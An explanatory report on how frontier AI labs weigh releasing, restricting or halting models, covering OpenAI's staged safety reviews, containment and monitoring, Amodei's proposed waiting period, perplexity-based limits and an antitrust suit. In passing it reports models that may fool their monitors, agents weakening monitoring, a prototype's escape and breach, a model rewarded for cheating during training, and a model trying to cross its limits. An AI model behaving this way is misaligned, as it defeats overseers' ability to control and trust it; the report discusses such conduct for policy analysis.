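Besides earning revenue, general release lets ordinary people benefit from the model and lets outsiders find faults that the developer missed. A company that runs the model on its own computers can also restrict or withdraw it if something goes wrong. However, a release suddenly multiplies the number of users and tasks, and some users will deliberately try to make the model cause harm. Competitors may also train their own models on its answers (distillation), and withdrawing the model would not undo this. If staff are right that the strongest models can fool their monitors, good results in pre-release tests are a weak reason to accept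 these risks.

A company could sell narrow products that offer some of a model's abilities without giving customers the whole model. Mills said some people see this as one solution, with products for business, science and mathematics. It suits mathematics particularly well because people can check a proof without access to the model. An Anthropic mathematician, for example, used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The approach suits software and laboratory methods less well, because a serious flaw may stay hidden until someone relies on the result.

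Companies can also offer the model itself to people they have vetted. OpenAI does this through Daybreak, a programme for cyber defenders, and Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief window in which AI gives them an advantage over attackers. Withholding the tools would waste that window. But vetting only screens out dishonest customers, while many of the year's incidents began when an agent failed at a task its own developer had set. An honest security firm could easily set a similar task. Selective access also lets an AI company decide which businesses get the best tools.

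Keeping a model internal prevents strangers from misusing it, makes distillation much harder and leaves the company with fewer users to monitor. But keeping the prototype internal did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, and employees tend to give a model more access than customers would. At OpenAI, a model that staff use for ordinary work can reach the internet, internal messages, source code and the company's infrastructure.

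Internal models also help build their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is uncertain. Anthropic has warned investors that misaligned models could corrupt their successors, and that risk becomes more pressing as Claude does more of this work.

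*AI Behind Closed Doors*, the 2025 primer on internal deployment, warned about this and about concentrated power. A small group with exclusive use of very capable AI could gain a large economic or political advantage before anyone outside knew the AI existed. Releasing a model does not remove that danger, since a company can keep a better one for itself. But a policy of never releasing the best models would make the gap between insiders and the public permanent.

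Outside scrutiny of an unreleased model would depend almost entirely on invitations from its developer. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff, which would help. But after Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's autumn study of AI research at the company, METR wrote that much of the hidden material had multiple plausible interpretations. Readers could not check whether another conclusion was more convincing than METR's. With a public model, they could at least run their own tests.

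The first argument for ending training is the researcher's worry that a smarter model could pass its tests by fooling the people who run them. If it could, no test result would justify building it. Ending training is also the only one of the four options that avoids creating another model that thieves could steal or staff could lose control of.

But if one company stops, its competitors can continue, and the models that already exist keep their faults. Developers mostly repair a model by training it further. In one Anthropic test, for example, Mythos 5.1 stayed within limits that Mythos 5 had often tried to cross. A halt could make an exception for repairs, but training a model to work reliably within limits may also make it more capable. Somebody would have to decide which training runs counted as repairs, and the company would have an incentive to classify as many as possible as repairs.

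### OpenAI's rules for each stage

On 18 November, OpenAI explained its own approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence of safety is too weak, the company can stop training or withhold the model. The SAG may examine decisions at any stage, and the SSC oversees the process.

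During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access, behind several layers of barriers, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. According to the document, research needs especially strict controls because the models have not finished their safety training and perform huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. Researchers may also run far more agents together than an ordinary customer would. In one project, 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

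A model must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it before employees can use it outside this isolated environment. OpenAI then screens employees' requests with the same classifiers it uses for the public. An automated reviewer normally checks the actions of employees' coding agents and sends risky ones back to the employee. OpenAI also monitors all internal use of its frontier models, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

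OpenAI rightly calls the move to internal deployment a major change in risk, because alignment and monitoring must now provide much of the protection that the sandbox provided before. These two protections had given OpenAI the most trouble that autumn. Astra's written reasoning had become less revealing, and agents had weakened the monitoring. A safety review before this stage is valuable only if OpenAI is willing to keep a useful model isolated when the safety evidence is poor.

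OpenAI has become much better prepared to stop a model. After the Hugging Face breach, it needed more than a week to find and shut down every version of the prototype. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on 9 November, describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers every use of a model on OpenAI's research infrastructure and works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the system fails, the models stop too.

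However, the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act. In September a person was reviewing the escape within about 18 minutes, but the work continued for much longer. If staff spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little time.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, also argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning (RL) run, ideally a full safety case of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. This would reverse the burden of proof that Miles Brundage had criticised in 2025. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still preparing its framework for them.

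OpenAI does not appear to have published its planned revision of the Preparedness Framework by early December. Much of the existing document dates from 2023, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. So although the company had changed many of its daily controls, it still had the old definitions of High and Critical, including the wording that had caused disputes in February and July.

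### Amodei's waiting period

These rules apply only to OpenAI, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to set binding rules for every frontier lab. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the argument into principles for legislation. Labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. The government could block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

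*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the wait a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement. If automated researchers could produce a much stronger model every 30 days, a lab without a wait could go through about 12 generations in a year. A 60-day wait would reduce this to about four, and a 90-day wait to about three. Even if building a model took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four.

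The proposal's main strength is that it covers internal use, which delaying a public launch does not affect. It would also give staff far more time to check a model than the 24 hours Anthropic spent on Mythos Preview before employees began using it. But somebody must define "much stronger", and a lab might avoid the rule by making several smaller improvements instead of one large one. A fixed wait also ends whether or not anyone has solved the problem. The government's power to block training might cover such cases, if officials had the expertise and evidence to use it. The wait would do little about a model that attacks outsiders while doing other work.

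### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring a model's progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended in an essay on 22 November.

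Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. As the model reads, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For each token that actually comes next, testers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it and reverse the sign. The average of these numbers is the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss:

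loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ  perplexity = *e*^loss

*N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct *i*th token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*).

OpenAI measures this on its internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. The losses below come from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The other two columns follow from the formula, where the probability is a geometric average.

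| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| Models begin to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

A seemingly small change in the score can therefore accompany a large change in what models can do. Under Pachocki's plan, labs would not cross the first limit until their ability to monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One advantage over a fixed wait is that a lab could not continue merely because enough time had passed.

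Perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, which would miss the progress researchers keep making in training better models with the same amount of computing. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity but was not sure that perplexity was the right measure. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric for many pacing systems and hoped other companies would publish their scores.

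On 4 December, Anthropic published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

His main objection is that loss measures only pre-training, so it misses any progress from RL. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Kaplan uses. Mowshowitz found a larger example in OpenAI's figures, which show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress during that time.

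Such a limit could even make development more dangerous. Kaplan argues that if labs could not improve pre-training, they would do more RL, the stage in which OpenAI accidentally rewarded the Hugging Face prototype for cheating. Pachocki's proposal allows other measurements alongside loss, so this objection applies only to relying on perplexity by itself.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. Each lab uses its own private code, so a lab could stay under a limit by choosing code that is harder to predict, and even honest labs' scores would not be directly comparable. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in how text is divided between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement, though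 Mowshowitz doubted this.

Mowshowitz thought the scores would be useful even if labs could not compare them at first, because the trend within one company's models matters most. That is a good reason to publish them and treat a sudden improvement as a warning, but a weaker basis for a binding limit, since every lab would be reporting on itself. The Rupture Brief points out that neither OpenAI essay provides for an outside verifier, while Kaplan's post calls for evaluators inside the labs. Without such evaluators, nobody outside a company could tell whether it had reached the limit or met the monitoring milestone.

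### Regulatory capture and the antitrust suit

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry has shaped its own regulation to benefit itself. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic had already faced this accusation for supporting regulation.

Anthropic would have something to gain. Large companies can more easily afford audits and safety staff, and a slowdown might help today's leaders stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. Karpf agreed that commercial competition could lead to terrible outcomes and thought regulation could change companies' incentives, but he objected to letting the industry police itself.

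The charge is a good reason to keep AI companies from writing the details, but it does not show that the rules would be bad. Amodei's waiting period would fall most heavily on labs that build much stronger models and rely on them for research, including Anthropic. Requirements that apply only to such labs would also spare most small companies. A rule written mainly to protect Anthropic would probably burden its weaker rivals more.

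Companies that slow down together without a law requiring it may face antitrust claims. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

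Public statements in favour of the same policy are fairly weak evidence of a secret agreement, since rivals can reach the same opinion separately. A shared perplexity limit would be easier to challenge, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. They could argue that the agreement protected the public, but they would be taking a legal risk. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell labs which safety information they may share and which joint limits would probably be challenged. A law that imposed the same limit on every lab would reduce the risk further, because companies would not need to agree among themselves.
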